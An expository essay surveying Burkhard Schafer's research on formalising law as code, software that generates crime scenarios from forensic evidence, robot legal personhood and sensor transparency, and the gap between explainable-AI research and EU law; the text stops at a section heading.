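# Burkhard Schafer on law, artificial intelligence and autonomous systems

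## Who Schafer is and how he relates law to computer code

Burkhard Schafer is Professor of Computational Legal Theory at Edinburgh Law School. He works on the use of computers in the justice system and on the laws that govern computers, often with statisticians, computer scientists and engineers. On his University of Edinburgh profile, he describes "computational legal theory" as the study of how far computers can represent legal thought, and of how technology changes legal ideas such as responsibility, harm and personhood.

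He studied theory of science, logic, theoretical linguistics, philosophy and law at Mainz, Munich, Florence and Lancaster. According to a CV on the University of Graz website, he has taught at Edinburgh since 1996 and has held his chair since 2010.

Much of his work has come out of two Edinburgh research centres. SCRIPT, which began in 1998, studies intellectual property and technology law. Schafer describes himself as a co-founder and its current director, but Edinburgh Law School's *About the SCRIPT Centre* names four other people as the founding co-directors. Its current staff list begins with Morshed Mannan for IT law, Amandine Léonard for intellectual property and Rachael Craufurd Smith for media law, followed by Schafer with no area given. The law school's page *Dr Amandine Léonard* gives her title as co-director, so the first three probably run the centre now.

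The other centre, the Joseph Bell Centre, opened on 1 March 2001 as the Centre for Forensic Statistics and Legal Reasoning. Edinburgh and Glasgow Caledonian universities staffed it with specialists, including Schafer, in statistics, law and artificial intelligence. It worked with a police forensic laboratory. Its founders wanted to reduce the misuse of forensic evidence, which at worst leads to miscarriages of justice.

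### Two halves of one field

Schafer described his field in an interview with the University of Graz, where he was a visiting fellow. The interview is undated, but his references to the UK's AI Summit and to the EU AI Act as a proposal place it in late 2023. One half of the field is legal informatics, the use of computers in legal work. In *ZOMBAIS* (2010), for example, Schafer considers whether software could help to interpret a will after the person who wrote it has died. The other half is IT law, the regulation of technology. He thinks the two overlap, and that both depend on two old questions from legal philosophy: what do people know when they "know the law", and what is a just society?

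His reason is practical. People need some view of what law is to judge whether a legal program gives the right answer, and some view of justice to judge whether using it does more good than harm. "Every legal technology application amplifies some aspects of justice and silences others", he said.

A British debate in 1996 shows how the two questions differ. A committee that Schafer chaired describes it in a chapter on legal services for AI4People, a European forum on the ethics of AI. Parliament was considering whether computers could decide social security claims without a human official. Some people asked how anyone could be certain that the program replicated the law, and what a citizen could do if it did not. Another concern was that, even with a perfect program, using machines to decide only the claims of benefit applicants might tell some of the state's most vulnerable citizens that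 they did not count. The committee notes that this concern is often missing from present debates, which concentrate on accuracy, bias and explanation.

### Turning a rule into code

Formalisation means rewriting a legal rule in a logical or programming language so that a computer can draw conclusions from it. Suppose a council by-law bans dogs from a playground but exempts assistance dogs. A programmer might first write that if an animal is a dog and is in the playground, its owner is in breach.

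A rule-based expert system stores many such if-then statements, prompts the user for the facts and works out what follows. In *The Argument Construction Set*, Gordon says that perhaps the most familiar example is Imperial College's program for the British Nationality Act. He writes that such systems rest on the view that a set of rules can adequately represent the law and that deduction is the central task in deciding a case.

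The exemption is hard to handle with plain deduction. In classical logic, a proved conclusion stays proved whatever facts are added, but new facts can overturn a legal conclusion. A warden who knows only that Rex is a dog in the playground concludes that his owner is in breach. The warden withdraws that conclusion on learning that Rex guides a blind parent, and returns to it if Rex's papers turn out to be forged. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor treats it in terms of competing arguments, where one argument can defeat another and a third can reinstate the defeated one.

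Computer scientists have logics that cope with exceptions, but using one forces the programmer to decide something the by-law leaves open. The programmer can write that a dog is barred unless the system has information that it is an assistance dog, or that a dog is barred only if the system has information that it is *not* one. The two versions agree whenever the system holds the relevant fact. When it doesn't, the first turns the blind parent away and the second lets any dog in. A lawyer would recognise this as a question about the burden of proof, and would be surprised that a programmer was settling it alone.

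Schafer argues more generally, in a book chapter called *Formalising law, or, the return of the Golem* (2023), that formalising the law already involves normative decisions and value commitments that society can't simply leave to software developers. He therefore questions the reputation of "good old fashioned" AI, the kind that dates from the 1980s and still drives many legal apps and chatbots, for being less opaque and so less dangerous than machine learning. He illustrates the problem with the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that carries out its maker's words to the letter. The playground program supports his argument. Anyone can read its rules, but a reader would find only one version of the dog rule and might never learn that there had been another.

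Real legislation has the same difficulty. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a road transport regulation as an example of "computable" law, meaning law that automatic procedures can enforce. The procedures for this regulation rely on the tachograph, a device that records a lorry's movements. The paper argues that computable laws should be unambiguous but sometimes aren't.

Suppose a regulation limits driving time, and a lorry in a traffic jam creeps forward for ten seconds of every minute for an hour. A program that counts every minute with any movement records sixty minutes of driving. A program that adds up the seconds records ten minutes, and one that classifies each minute by what the lorry did for most of it records none. If the regulation doesn't define "driving", the programmer decides how much of the hour counts. The limit exists to keep tired people off the road. A court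 could consider that purpose when the wording was unclear, but none of the three programs can.

### "Code as law"

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in the late 1990s that "code is law". He meant that the design of software constrains what people do online, much as legal rules constrain them elsewhere. Schafer prefers "code as law", and in the University of Graz interview he gave two objections to Lessig's phrase. It makes regulation by software look inevitable, as if people had discovered it, like gravity. It also implies that nothing is lost when software replaces a legal rule, since the two are supposed to be identical.

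Schafer argues that code "counts as" law only if people decide that it should. He borrows the phrase from the philosopher John Searle, who said that printed paper counts as money because people collectively treat it that way. The decision may be good in some contexts and very bad in others. Schafer compares coding a law to translating a text. Translation is always possible, even trivially so, but it loses part of the original meaning and adds shades of meaning that the original never had. The tachograph programs, for example, lose the purpose of the rule and add a definition of a minute.

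The objection about inevitability applies more to the slogan than to Lessig, who stressed that people write code and could write it differently. Schafer allows that the implication was probably unintentional. The point about translation is more useful, because anyone who builds or buys legal software can check what its version of the law has lost and whether the task needs it.

How much is lost in turning law into code depends on the task. Labelling the parts of a statute so that a computer can find them loses very little, but a program that refuses someone's claim may lose more. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, places such tools on a spectrum of impact on law, with structural mark-up and drafting software at the first stage and automated analysis of rules at the next. Schafer's phrase "code as law" also appears in the subtitle of Diver's *Digisprudence*, a book in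 a series that Schafer co-edits. Qiu, Lu and Schafer (2024) take the comparison between law and code further in *Formalisation Memories*, which combines translation studies with ideas from software design and architecture to propose a new way of using computational models of law for AI safety.

The AI4People committee turned this caution into a requirement for developers. Anyone proposing a legal technology should state at the outset what problem it solves, what problems it will not solve and what problems it may create. The problems it may create are the hardest to identify, because some appear only when everyone uses the tool. The committee's example is a program that predicts the outcome of a court case from past decisions. One lawyer can use it to spare a client a hopeless and expensive lawsuit. But if all lawyers use it, certain kinds of case stop reaching the courts because similar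 cases once failed, and the courts lose the chance to change the law.

The committee also thought that different types of software affect the law in different ways. Simple rule-based systems favour formal equality but cope badly with cases outside their categories. Data-driven systems could take far more of a person's circumstances into account, but in the extreme they would give everyone a personal law and end equality before the law. Legal systems have always had to balance formal equality with attention to individual circumstances, and the committee feared that the choice of software would determine that balance without public debate.

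Language models have changed the technology since then, but a form of the translation problem remains. Many legal research tools now search a collection of documents for passages similar to the user's question and have a model write an answer from them. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that this method misses a basic fact about legal texts, which is that their validity depends on formal and institutional conditions, not on probability. For example, a statute may match a question word for word even though it has been repealed.

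### How law redefines scientific facts

Schafer's profile also raises the more abstract question of how law, "understood as a system", can communicate with systems outside it. The vocabulary comes from systems theory, particularly the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of systems, such as law and science, that each handle events in their own terms. *Mind the Gap!* (2023), which applies Luhmann to AI, describes law's basic distinction as the one between legal and illegal.

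In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) use a phrase from this tradition to describe law as "cognitively open but normatively closed". Courts take in facts from outside, including scientific ones, but legal norms determine what those facts mean in law. Their example is causation, a term scientists use descriptively, to explain what they observe. Lawyers use it to help decide who should be held responsible for what happened, so not every scientific cause counts as a legal cause.

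Suppose a careless driver injures a cyclist, who is then killed when lightning strikes the ambulance taking him to hospital. Without the driver's mistake the cyclist would not have been in the ambulance, so a scientist can count it as a cause of his death. Many courts would still hold that the driver caused the injury but not the death, because the lightning was too remote from anything the driver did wrong.

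Engineers who see lawyers treat a technical term in this way often conclude that the lawyers have misunderstood it. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that some technology law is misguided for that reason. More often, they argue, the misunderstanding is mutual and even necessary, since law "cannot but distort" scientific concepts if it is to follow its own logic. They apply the argument to the word "transparency", and call the resulting mismatch between AI research and EU law the transparency gap. They advise engineers to anticipate the distortion and to give up trying to solve the legal problem in software. This position can excuse bad drafting, because a legislator who has got a technology wrong can claim to have redefined it, so someone still has to distinguish mistakes from redefinitions.

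### Advisory work and the debate about AI

Several public and professional bodies have sought Schafer's advice. In 2018 he gave evidence on algorithms in the justice system to the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer gives evidence to Law Society of England and Wales* (2018) reports that he discussed certifying legal AI applications the way the profession certifies human practitioners, and what this would mean for insurers. The idea fits his view of code, since a certificate makes the decision to rely on a program explicit and makes someone responsible for that decision. The AI4People committee produced 23 principles for legal AI, which Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Schafer publishes Principles for Ethical Legal AI paper with expert group* (2021) announced. He was also an investigator on the TAS Governance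 Node, a project on the regulation of autonomous systems.

In Scotland he sat on an independent advisory group on policing technology, which the justice secretary set up in 2020 after a dispute over "cyber kiosks", the devices that Police Scotland used for digital triage. Edinburgh Law School's *Independent Advisory Group on Emerging Technologies publishes report* (2023) summarises the group's findings and 18 recommendations, which include statutory codes of practice for live facial recognition and a human rights assessment in the business case for any new technology. The group found no significant gaps in existing legislation, but thought robots might need new laws if the police ever considered using them for enforcement.

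In the University of Graz interview, Schafer complained that discussion of "trustworthy" AI, at the UK summit for instance, had narrowed to engineering questions that "slightly less bad" computing techniques could in principle solve. The benefits debate of 1996 supports his point, because some people objected to being judged by a machine at all, and a more accurate program would not have addressed their objection.

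He also dismissed what he called "equally misguided fearmongering about a future 'singularity'", the supposed moment when AI begins to improve itself beyond human control. People who take loss of control seriously can answer that their concern doesn't depend on such a moment. It requires only that systems act on their own in ways their makers did not intend and cannot quickly stop, and testing is the way to find out whether a given system does this. The AI4People committee, which Schafer chaired, described how a similar loss of control could happen more slowly. If AI systems undermined the law, the law would lose its ability to control how people use them.

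## Software that builds crime scenarios from forensic evidence

Detectives need a theory of what happened before they know where to look, and they sometimes settle on one too early. Schafer worked on this problem with the computer scientist Jeroen Keppens. Their paper *Murdered by persons unknown* (2004) describes a police officer who finds a home owner dead in his flat, with wounds that a blunt instrument could have caused, a broken window and a stepladder outside. The officer will probably suspect that a burglar climbed in and killed the owner, but the owner may have been doing repairs when he had a heart attack and fell, while the ladder went through the window.

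Britain set up a royal commission on criminal justice in 1991, after a series of wrongful convictions such as those of the Birmingham Six and the Guildford Four. Studies of such cases repeatedly found that police had chosen a likely suspect early and then looked for evidence against that person. In *Knowledge Based Crime Scenario Modelling* (2006), Keppens and Schafer blame this on a general human preference for information that confirms what we already believe, and on a police culture that counts a case as solved when someone is convicted. They accept that detectives can't work without theories. They wanted software that would remind detectives of alternative theories and suggest how to choose between them.

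Keppens and Zeleznikow, in *A Model Based Reasoning Approach for Generating Plausible Crime Scenarios from Evidence* (2003), proposed storing the component events of crimes rather than whole cases. Looking up the closest past case works for burglaries, which resemble one another, but a murder may be close to unique. Even in an unusual killing, though, suffocation tends to leave the same marks on the body. A modest number of such events can also combine into a very large number of scenarios. Schafer and Keppens developed this idea at the Joseph Bell Centre and afterwards.

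### From a body to a set of scenarios

The 2006 paper follows one case, in which police find a man called John Doe hanging from a rope. The user enters this as evidence and adds that a psychologist and a medical examiner are available.

The program's knowledge base consists mainly of scenario fragments, which are descriptions of component events. Each has an "if" part, an "assuming" part and a "then" part. For example, *if* an injury caused a person's death and there is a medical examiner, *assuming* that the examiner investigates the cause and identifies it correctly, *then* there will be a report naming that injury. The fragment mentions no particular person, so the program can apply it to any case.

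The program starts with the evidence and searches for fragments whose "then" part matches it. According to one fragment, police will find a hanging body if a person was hanging and could not end the hanging. The program adds both conditions as possible causes, then looks for fragments that would explain them, and continues until it reaches assumptions it can't explain further, such as that John Doe was suicidal. Logicians call reasoning from effects to possible causes "abduction". In John Doe's case, the program finds three possible explanations, which are suicide, a killing by someone else and an accident during autoerotic asphyxiation.

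The program then applies the fragments forwards to work out what else each cause would have produced. If John Doe was suicidal, a psychologist who read his diary and talked to his relatives would probably find signs of it. If someone overpowered him, he may have defensive injuries. Asphyxiation may have left petechiae (small red or purple spots) on his eyes.

Finally, the program applies rules about what can't be true together. For example, a person can't both hang himself and be hanged by someone else. The program uses an assumption-based truth maintenance system to record the assumptions behind every conclusion, and it rejects any set of assumptions that breaks a rule. Each remaining set that explains all the evidence without unnecessary assumptions gives one scenario. Many scenarios share events, which the program stores only once.

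A detective can then query the result. In the paper's example, the user asks whether a knife near the body rules out an accident. The program finds a scenario in which the death was accidental and John Doe had planned to cut himself free with the knife. The user can also ask what evidence would separate two hypotheses. Defensive injuries would point to homicide, but petechiae would not help, since they are a sign of asphyxiation, which occurs in the suicide, homicide and accident scenarios.

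*A Scenario Driven Decision Support System for Serious Crime Investigation* (Shen, Keppens and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version that also looks for innocent causes of evidence that nobody has collected yet. Gunpowder residue on the hands, for instance, is weaker evidence against a suspect who hunts at weekends.

### When two descriptions may fit one person

The early program handled unknown people badly. In *Assumption Based Peg Unification for Crime Scenario Modelling*, Keppens and Schafer give the example of a man who died at home from a single shot at close range. Police found no gun. One witness heard a male voice shouting threats just before the shot, and another saw a suspicious person run from the house. The scenario fragments that explain the threats, the shooting and the missing gun each mention an unknown person. The program could not distinguish a scenario with three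 different people from one in which a single killer did all three things.

Their solution comes from linguistics, where a "peg" is a placeholder for someone or something whose identity is not yet known. The program gives every unknown person a separate peg. Whenever a step in the reasoning works only if two pegs stand for the same person, the program records "these are the same" as an assumption. It can then test that assumption against its rules, like any other.

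Suppose one witness heard a man and the other saw a woman running away. If both are right, they noticed two different people, either of whom could be the killer. The program keeps both possibilities open. It also treats each witness's accuracy as an assumption, because a witness may be wrong about the kind of person they heard or saw.

Other things being equal, the program chooses scenarios with fewer people. This is a reasonable way to keep the list short, but the simplest story may be false. In one of the paper's scenarios, the victim shouts the threats himself during a delusion and then shoots himself, and a passer-by takes the gun. The program can still find such a story because it searches for the simplest scenario under each main hypothesis, including suicide.

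Pegs also suit the common defence argument that "someone else" could have committed the murder, made without accusing anyone in particular. Scots law has a separate defence, called incrimination, for naming another culprit. In the 2004 paper, Keppens and Schafer argued that ordinary logic fails to distinguish the two, because it treats "someone" as a reference to an actual person. A peg allows both sides to discuss a possible other culprit without agreeing that one existed.

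### Choosing what to examine next

Logic is enough when a single fact can eliminate a theory. If Jones was somewhere else at the time of the murder, he did not commit it. But most evidence only makes a theory more or less likely. Shen and colleagues imagine two suspects: Jones, who may have entered through the garden as a burglar, and Miller, who may have fought with the victim over rent. Police could look for pollen on Jones's clothes or for the victim's fibres on Miller's. If they can run only one test, they need to know which is likely to be more informative.

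Keppens, Shen and Schafer, in *Probabilistic Abductive Computation of Evidence Collection Strategies in Crime Investigation* (2005), therefore added probabilities to the fragments. The program combines the fragments into a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain events whose probabilities show how evidence about one event changes belief in the others. Each assumption has a starting probability, and each fragment gives the probability of its result. For example, an investigator who examines eyes with petechiae will report the petechiae with probability 0.99.

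Two fragments may affect the same event. In the paper's figures, a man with a habit of autoerotic hanging has a 10% chance of showing no previous hangings, and a man with past suicide attempts has a 70% chance. If both descriptions fit John Doe, the program multiplies these figures to get 7%. This is correct only if the two causes work independently, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

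To compare possible tests, the program uses entropy, a measure of how widely belief is spread over competing hypotheses. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each test, the program calculates the entropy that would remain after each possible result, then averages these values, weighting each by how likely that result is. The best test has the lowest average.

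In an invented example, a detective gives homicide and suicide a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is 1 bit. Test A comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the death was a homicide and 0.2 if it was a suicide. For test B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of homicide after a positive result | 0.8 | 0.6 |
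| Probability of homicide after a negative result | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected entropy after the test | 0.72 bits | 0.97 bits |

Test A removes more than a quarter of the uncertainty and test B only about 3%, so the detective should do test A first.

In John Doe's case, the program starts with probabilities of 0.22 for homicide, 0.33 for suicide and 0.45 for an accident, which give an entropy of 1.53 bits. A toxicology test for anaesthetics would reduce this only to an expected 1.49, mainly because it would probably find nothing. (The paper seems to have swapped the starting figures for suicide and accident, since they don't fit its probabilities after the test. The entropy is the same either way.)

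If the test does find anaesthetic, however, accident becomes unlikely, and the main question is whether John Doe killed himself or someone else killed him. Entropy is then 1.38 bits. Analysing the knot would cut it by an expected 29%, examining the body by 19% and searching for a cutting instrument by 14%. Looking for signs of previous hangings would hardly reduce it, and checking the eyes for petechiae would not reduce it at all.

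The program shows the whole ranking, because detectives must also consider cost, legal limits and evidence that may soon disappear. It evaluates only one step ahead, so it may miss a pair of tests that are weak separately but strong together. The paper gives a formula for comparing sequences of tests, but it requires more computation.

### Guessed probabilities and missing crimes

The researchers built a working prototype and demonstrated the method on realistic examples. The full network for John Doe's death has 43 variables. They chose the probabilities in the example arbitrarily, to illustrate the calculations. They did not report a trial with detectives or a comparison with solved cases, so these papers do not show whether the software would improve an investigation.

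Real probabilities would be hard to find. Laboratories have good data on DNA, but nobody has counted how often killers drug their victims before staging a hanging. Experts would have to estimate such figures, and Keppens and colleagues concede that expressing these estimates as precise numbers makes them look more exact than they are. They suggest also recording how imprecise the estimates are, and point to research on how much a result changes when the estimates change.

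They also reply that the program helps police find evidence and should not be used to weigh it in court. An inexperienced detective may underestimate how common suicides and autoerotic accidents are, and even a rough starting probability could correct that, but a court has to decide such matters for itself.

This reply is fairly strong, because a ranking can be right even when the probabilities behind it are wrong. In the invented example, test A ranks above test B whatever initial probability the detective gives to homicide, short of certainty. The initial probabilities matter more when there are three or more hypotheses, since a test that distinguishes suicide from accident is of little use if both are already very unlikely.

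Investigation and trial may be hard to keep separate. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* lists Bayesian networks built for entire cases, from the Sacco and Vanzetti trial to a recent Dutch supermarket robbery. In *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, Mackor (2025) asks whether such models can guide judges. Van Leeuwen and Hampson warn in *Casing the Joint* that estimates that look reasonable individually can have unexpected implications when a network combines them. Hampson and van Leeuwen (2026) also use networks that keep the variables and the links between them but leave out the numbers.

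Crimes missing from the knowledge base are a more serious difficulty. The program can find every scenario that its fragments allow, but someone has to write the fragments. The 2006 version could explain defensive injuries only by an attack on John Doe. It had no fragment for a fight the day before, so it would have overstated such injuries as evidence of murder. A detective who trusted its list might still settle too early on a theory that the program seemed to support.

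Keppens and Schafer can reply that the program combines fragments in ways their writers never planned, so it can handle an unfamiliar crime made up of familiar events. Its designers can also add a hypothesis meaning "none of the above", which makes the list complete but doesn't help a detective decide what to look for.

### Tests against simulated crimes

A Bayesian network of a real crime is difficult to check because nobody knows the true probabilities, so van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023) simulated a crime in *Using Agent-Based Simulations to Evaluate Bayesian Networks for Criminal Scenarios*. The method they tested is related to Keppens and Schafer's program, but people build the network by hand around complete scenarios.

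In the simulation, a young person and an old person with a valuable object walk around the main square in Groningen. The young person may steal the object, the old person may drop it, or nothing may happen to it. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times and recorded how often each outcome occurred with each combination of four pieces of evidence, such as camera footage and a psychologist's report. They compared these frequencies with the predictions of networks built by hand and networks that an algorithm had learned from the data.

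Both kinds of network closely matched the true frequencies for combinations of evidence that could occur. The average distance was 0.025 for the handmade network and 0.021 for the learned one, where zero is a perfect match. When the researchers rounded the probabilities to seven values, to imitate a human expert's rough estimates, the handmade network's distance rose to 0.074.

Rounding also turned some tiny probabilities into zeros, which unexpectedly let the handmade network reject every combination of evidence that could never occur. This suggests that experts should first work out what is impossible, which they may know better than they know exact probabilities.

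The researchers took the handmade network's probabilities from the simulation itself, which gave the network an important advantage. The test therefore shows that a network built around scenarios can represent a crime well when its probabilities are right or nearly right, but it does not show whether experts could supply them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to real investigations, where nobody knows whether the list of scenarios is complete.

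They took up that problem in *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (2026), which compares several ways of building the networks. All performed well when the scenarios covered every possibility, but some gave inaccurate probabilities when the scenarios left possibilities out. The method that defines each scenario as a combination of events did well in both cases. This result is encouraging for Keppens and Schafer, who also build scenarios from events, although their program would still need a fragment for each event that mattered.

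## What robots and AI systems should disclose, and who owes duties to whom

Keppens and Schafer's software gives detectives advice they can ignore, but a robot acts among people who may never have agreed to deal with it. If it injures one of them, legal rules must determine who pays, and one proposal was to make the robot itself liable.

### Electronic persons

In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study ways of compensating victims of damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a new legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

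The model is the company, a legal person that can own money and be sued, while its shareholders normally risk only what they invested. Members worried that a robot that kept learning after its sale might do harm that no human could have foreseen, leaving nobody at fault. But the resolution placed responsibility on humans for the time being, and proposed that a trainer's share of it should grow with the length of the robot's training.

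More than 150 experts and industry leaders signed an open letter to the Commission against giving robots legal personality. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood*. The Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI in three resolutions of October 2020. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, from the Brussels research group CDSL, calls the rejection a mistake.

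Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes an economic objection in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them, each with little money. If a delivery firm made each of its hundred robots a separate legal person with €1,000, a cyclist injured by one robot could recover only €1,000, however rich the firm was. Many entities may also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

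Some US states have passed laws denying AI systems personhood. Heather Alexander of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship and Lucius Caviola argued in September 2026 that it was too early for such bans. EU law regulates robots as products. Mahler's *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) describes a new Machinery Regulation that covers robots whose behaviour changes as they learn.

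In *I Spy, with my Little Sensor* (2017), Schafer and Lilian Edwards, an internet law specialist then at Strathclyde University, also treat robots as artefacts. They argue that nobody owes a duty to a robot, but people owe one another duties concerning the things they own. For example, someone who burns down a neighbour's barn wrongs the neighbour, not the barn. They ask what such duties people have around robots, and what robot designers owe them in return.

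### A rule against deceptive robots

Schafer and Edwards start from five principles, which Edwards and others drafted in 2010 in a group convened by two UK research councils. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Principles of Robotics* that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots how to behave, whereas real rules should bind the people who design, sell and use them. The group also wanted the public to be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars.

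Principle 4, the hardest of the five to word, prohibits designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and requires that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group had in mind people who become attached to a robot toy or companion. A manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs, and charge the owner to meet them. The group did not object to a robot that seems intelligent, provided that anyone dealing with it can find out what it is.

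Schafer and Edwards propose extending it to sensors. People protect their privacy with curtains, hedges and whispers, which work only if they know what an observer can see or hear. A Victorian householder knew roughly what the butler could notice and knew that the butler would knock before entering the bedroom. But a domestic robot may detect heat through a closed door.

A robot can also mislead people who know that it is a machine. If it has two eyes at the front, they tend to assume that it sees only forwards and only in ordinary light. Internet videos show people "sneaking up" from behind on Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot. Schafer and Edwards therefore advise designers not to put forward-looking eyes on a robot that senses infrared in every direction, or at least to show its real abilities in some other way. They cite research on eye contact with robots but concede that their claim needs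 stronger evidence. It would be easy to test by asking people where they would stand to avoid being recorded by robots with different faces.

### Visible sensors and sabotage

Openness about sensors can conflict with safety. If a robot slows down when its sensors detect a person nearby, vandals who paint over the sensors could cause it to hit someone. Its designer could prevent this by hiding the sensors, but then passers-by would not know that the robot was recording them, or how to avoid being recorded.

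Schafer and Edwards argue that the right design depends on what the designer may assume about other people. A trusting designer would rely on a general social duty not to interfere with what a robot senses or learns. A more cautious one would rely on a narrower legal duty to avoid foreseeably dangerous interference. The most cautious would not count on cooperation at all, since some people break the law. Visible sensors carry much more risk under this last assumption, and the paper leaves the choice open.

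For physical safety, the cautious assumption seems right. Under EU product liability law, the maker of a defective product remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else's act contributed to the damage. A company that trusts the public too much may therefore have to compensate the victim.

But guarding against sabotage doesn't always require hidden sensors. A robot can stop when something blocks its view, although stopping in the middle of a road may be dangerous. Its maker can also disclose what the robot senses without revealing where each sensor is. A sign saying that the robot records heat and sound in all directions would warn passers-by without helping vandals much.

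### Openness in exchange for cooperation

Schafer and Edwards propose that designers display what their robots can sense and that, in return, the public let robots have the information they need to operate safely, even where privacy or copyright law would allow people to withhold it. People would also refrain from "gaslighting" robots, which means manipulating their sensors in ways that could foreseeably cause danger.

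Their example is a robot that guides a visually impaired visitor around an art gallery. To avoid hitting walls and other robots, it may have to photograph the exhibits and share the images with those robots. The gallery may forbid photography, and the artists may hold copyright. Some countries already permit copying for a purely functional purpose, but it is less clear whether this covers sharing images among several machines. Under the bargain, the gallery would have at least an ethical duty to allow the photography and sharing needed for safety.

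People who give more than the law demands should get something back. Schafer and Edwards compare them to volunteers in medical research, whose data must not be used to raise their insurance premiums and who may get a discount on a drug they helped develop.

In the paper's main example, a factory robot watches workers to learn how to move safely around them. It should not have false eyes if it detects people by heat and sound, because a worker who turns away to smoke an unauthorised cigarette would wrongly think the robot couldn't detect it. In return, the workers should let the robot observe them when safety depends on it.

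However, in learning to be safe, the robot may also learn the movements that the workers took years to perfect and that make them valuable. Schafer and Edwards argue that the company must not use what the robot learned for safety to replace the workers, and that it should ideally reward them if the robot becomes a commercial success. Designers could help by deleting the data once it has served its purpose, or by labelling the robot's output as made with the workers' assistance.

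This is the paper's most original idea, and the hardest to enforce. Data protection law limits the purposes for which a company can use personal data, but Schafer and Edwards doubt that it covers this information. Intellectual property law does not protect the workers' contribution, and the workers would struggle to prove which of the robot's skills came from them. Unlike medical volunteers, who can refuse to take part, workers who refuse to be observed may lose their jobs. A collective agreement or a new statute would protect them better than relying on the designer's good intentions.

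### Who answers for confusing a robot?

The bargain raises liability questions that Schafer and Edwards leave open. Someone who deliberately teaches a robot dangerous behaviour might be liable for negligence, or even commit an offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act. But UK law recognises no general duty to tell strangers the truth, so a person who gives a tourist false directions normally breaks no law. Misdirecting a lost child seems different, and a machine that is still learning might resemble the child.

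They also ask whether people have a duty to set a good example. An adult might have an ethical reason not to cross at a red light while a child is watching, and a robot that learns from pedestrians could pick up the same bad habit. People whose behaviour trains a machine might, in turn, have a claim to some of what it produces.

The European Parliament's idea of increasing a trainer's responsibility with the length of the training suits a company that trains a robot for months. It doesn't settle these questions, because a pedestrian who passes the robot every morning also helps to train it, without being asked. A sensible rule would distinguish people who intend to cause danger from those who behave as they always have, and would leave the maker to allow for ordinary bad behaviour.

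### Machines that use and make creative works

The gallery robot belongs to a wider project on copyright. Schafer, Komuves and colleagues introduced the project in *A fourth law of robotics* (2015), where they asked how copyright should work when robots both consume and produce art. In his account of the project, Schafer reports that copyright unintentionally obstructs machine learning, which needs access to existing works, and that legal systems either leave machine-made works unprotected or overprotect them by treating them like human works. In *The Future of IP Law in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gives UK law as an example of possible overprotection, because software can produce such works in huge quantities with almost no effort. The project also explored robots designed to comply with copyright. Researchers modelled how copyright interacts with data protection and disability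 law so that a care robot, for instance, could lawfully read to a child. Schafer thinks digital rights management, the unpopular software that stops customers copying films and games, could also help owners keep their own machines within the law.

### The transparency gap

Sensor labels show what a machine senses, but not why an AI system refused someone a loan. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build tools to explain such decisions. In a 2023 paper, Gyevnar and colleagues compared this research with the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The TAS Governance Node helped fund the paper.

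The "transparency gap" in the paper's title is a difference of purpose. XAI treats transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, while EU law treats it as a means to other ends, such as accountability and human rights. Suppose a tool reports that an applicant's income contributed most to a bank's refusal. That may satisfy an engineer, but the applicant also needs to know whether the bank had the right figure and how to challenge the decision.

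The draft Act contained two kinds of transparency. User-empowering transparency helps people operate a high-risk system, such as one for facial recognition, and interpret its output. It includes clear instructions and tools for human oversight. Compliance-oriented transparency helps show that the system meets the legal requirements, through technical documentation, risk management and logs.

The draft's term "user" was misleading because it mainly meant the organisation operating the system, which was the bank in the loan example. Neither kind of transparency gave the applicant a right to an explanation.

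The applicant had to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2023 lawyers still disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Some thought the right to contest a decision mattered more. Edwards and Michael Veale had warned that a right to an explanation could be illusory, because a company could keep making poor decisions as long as it explained them.

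The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the argument. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. XAI researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and it can help someone contest a decision.

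Article 86 of the final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a right for people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A chart of the algorithm's most important inputs would not be enough on its own, because it leaves out what the staff did with the output. Article 86 therefore supports the paper's claim that legal transparency concerns more than the algorithm. Edwards and Veale's worry remains, because the right to an explanation doesn't include a right to a better decision.

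### Four proposals

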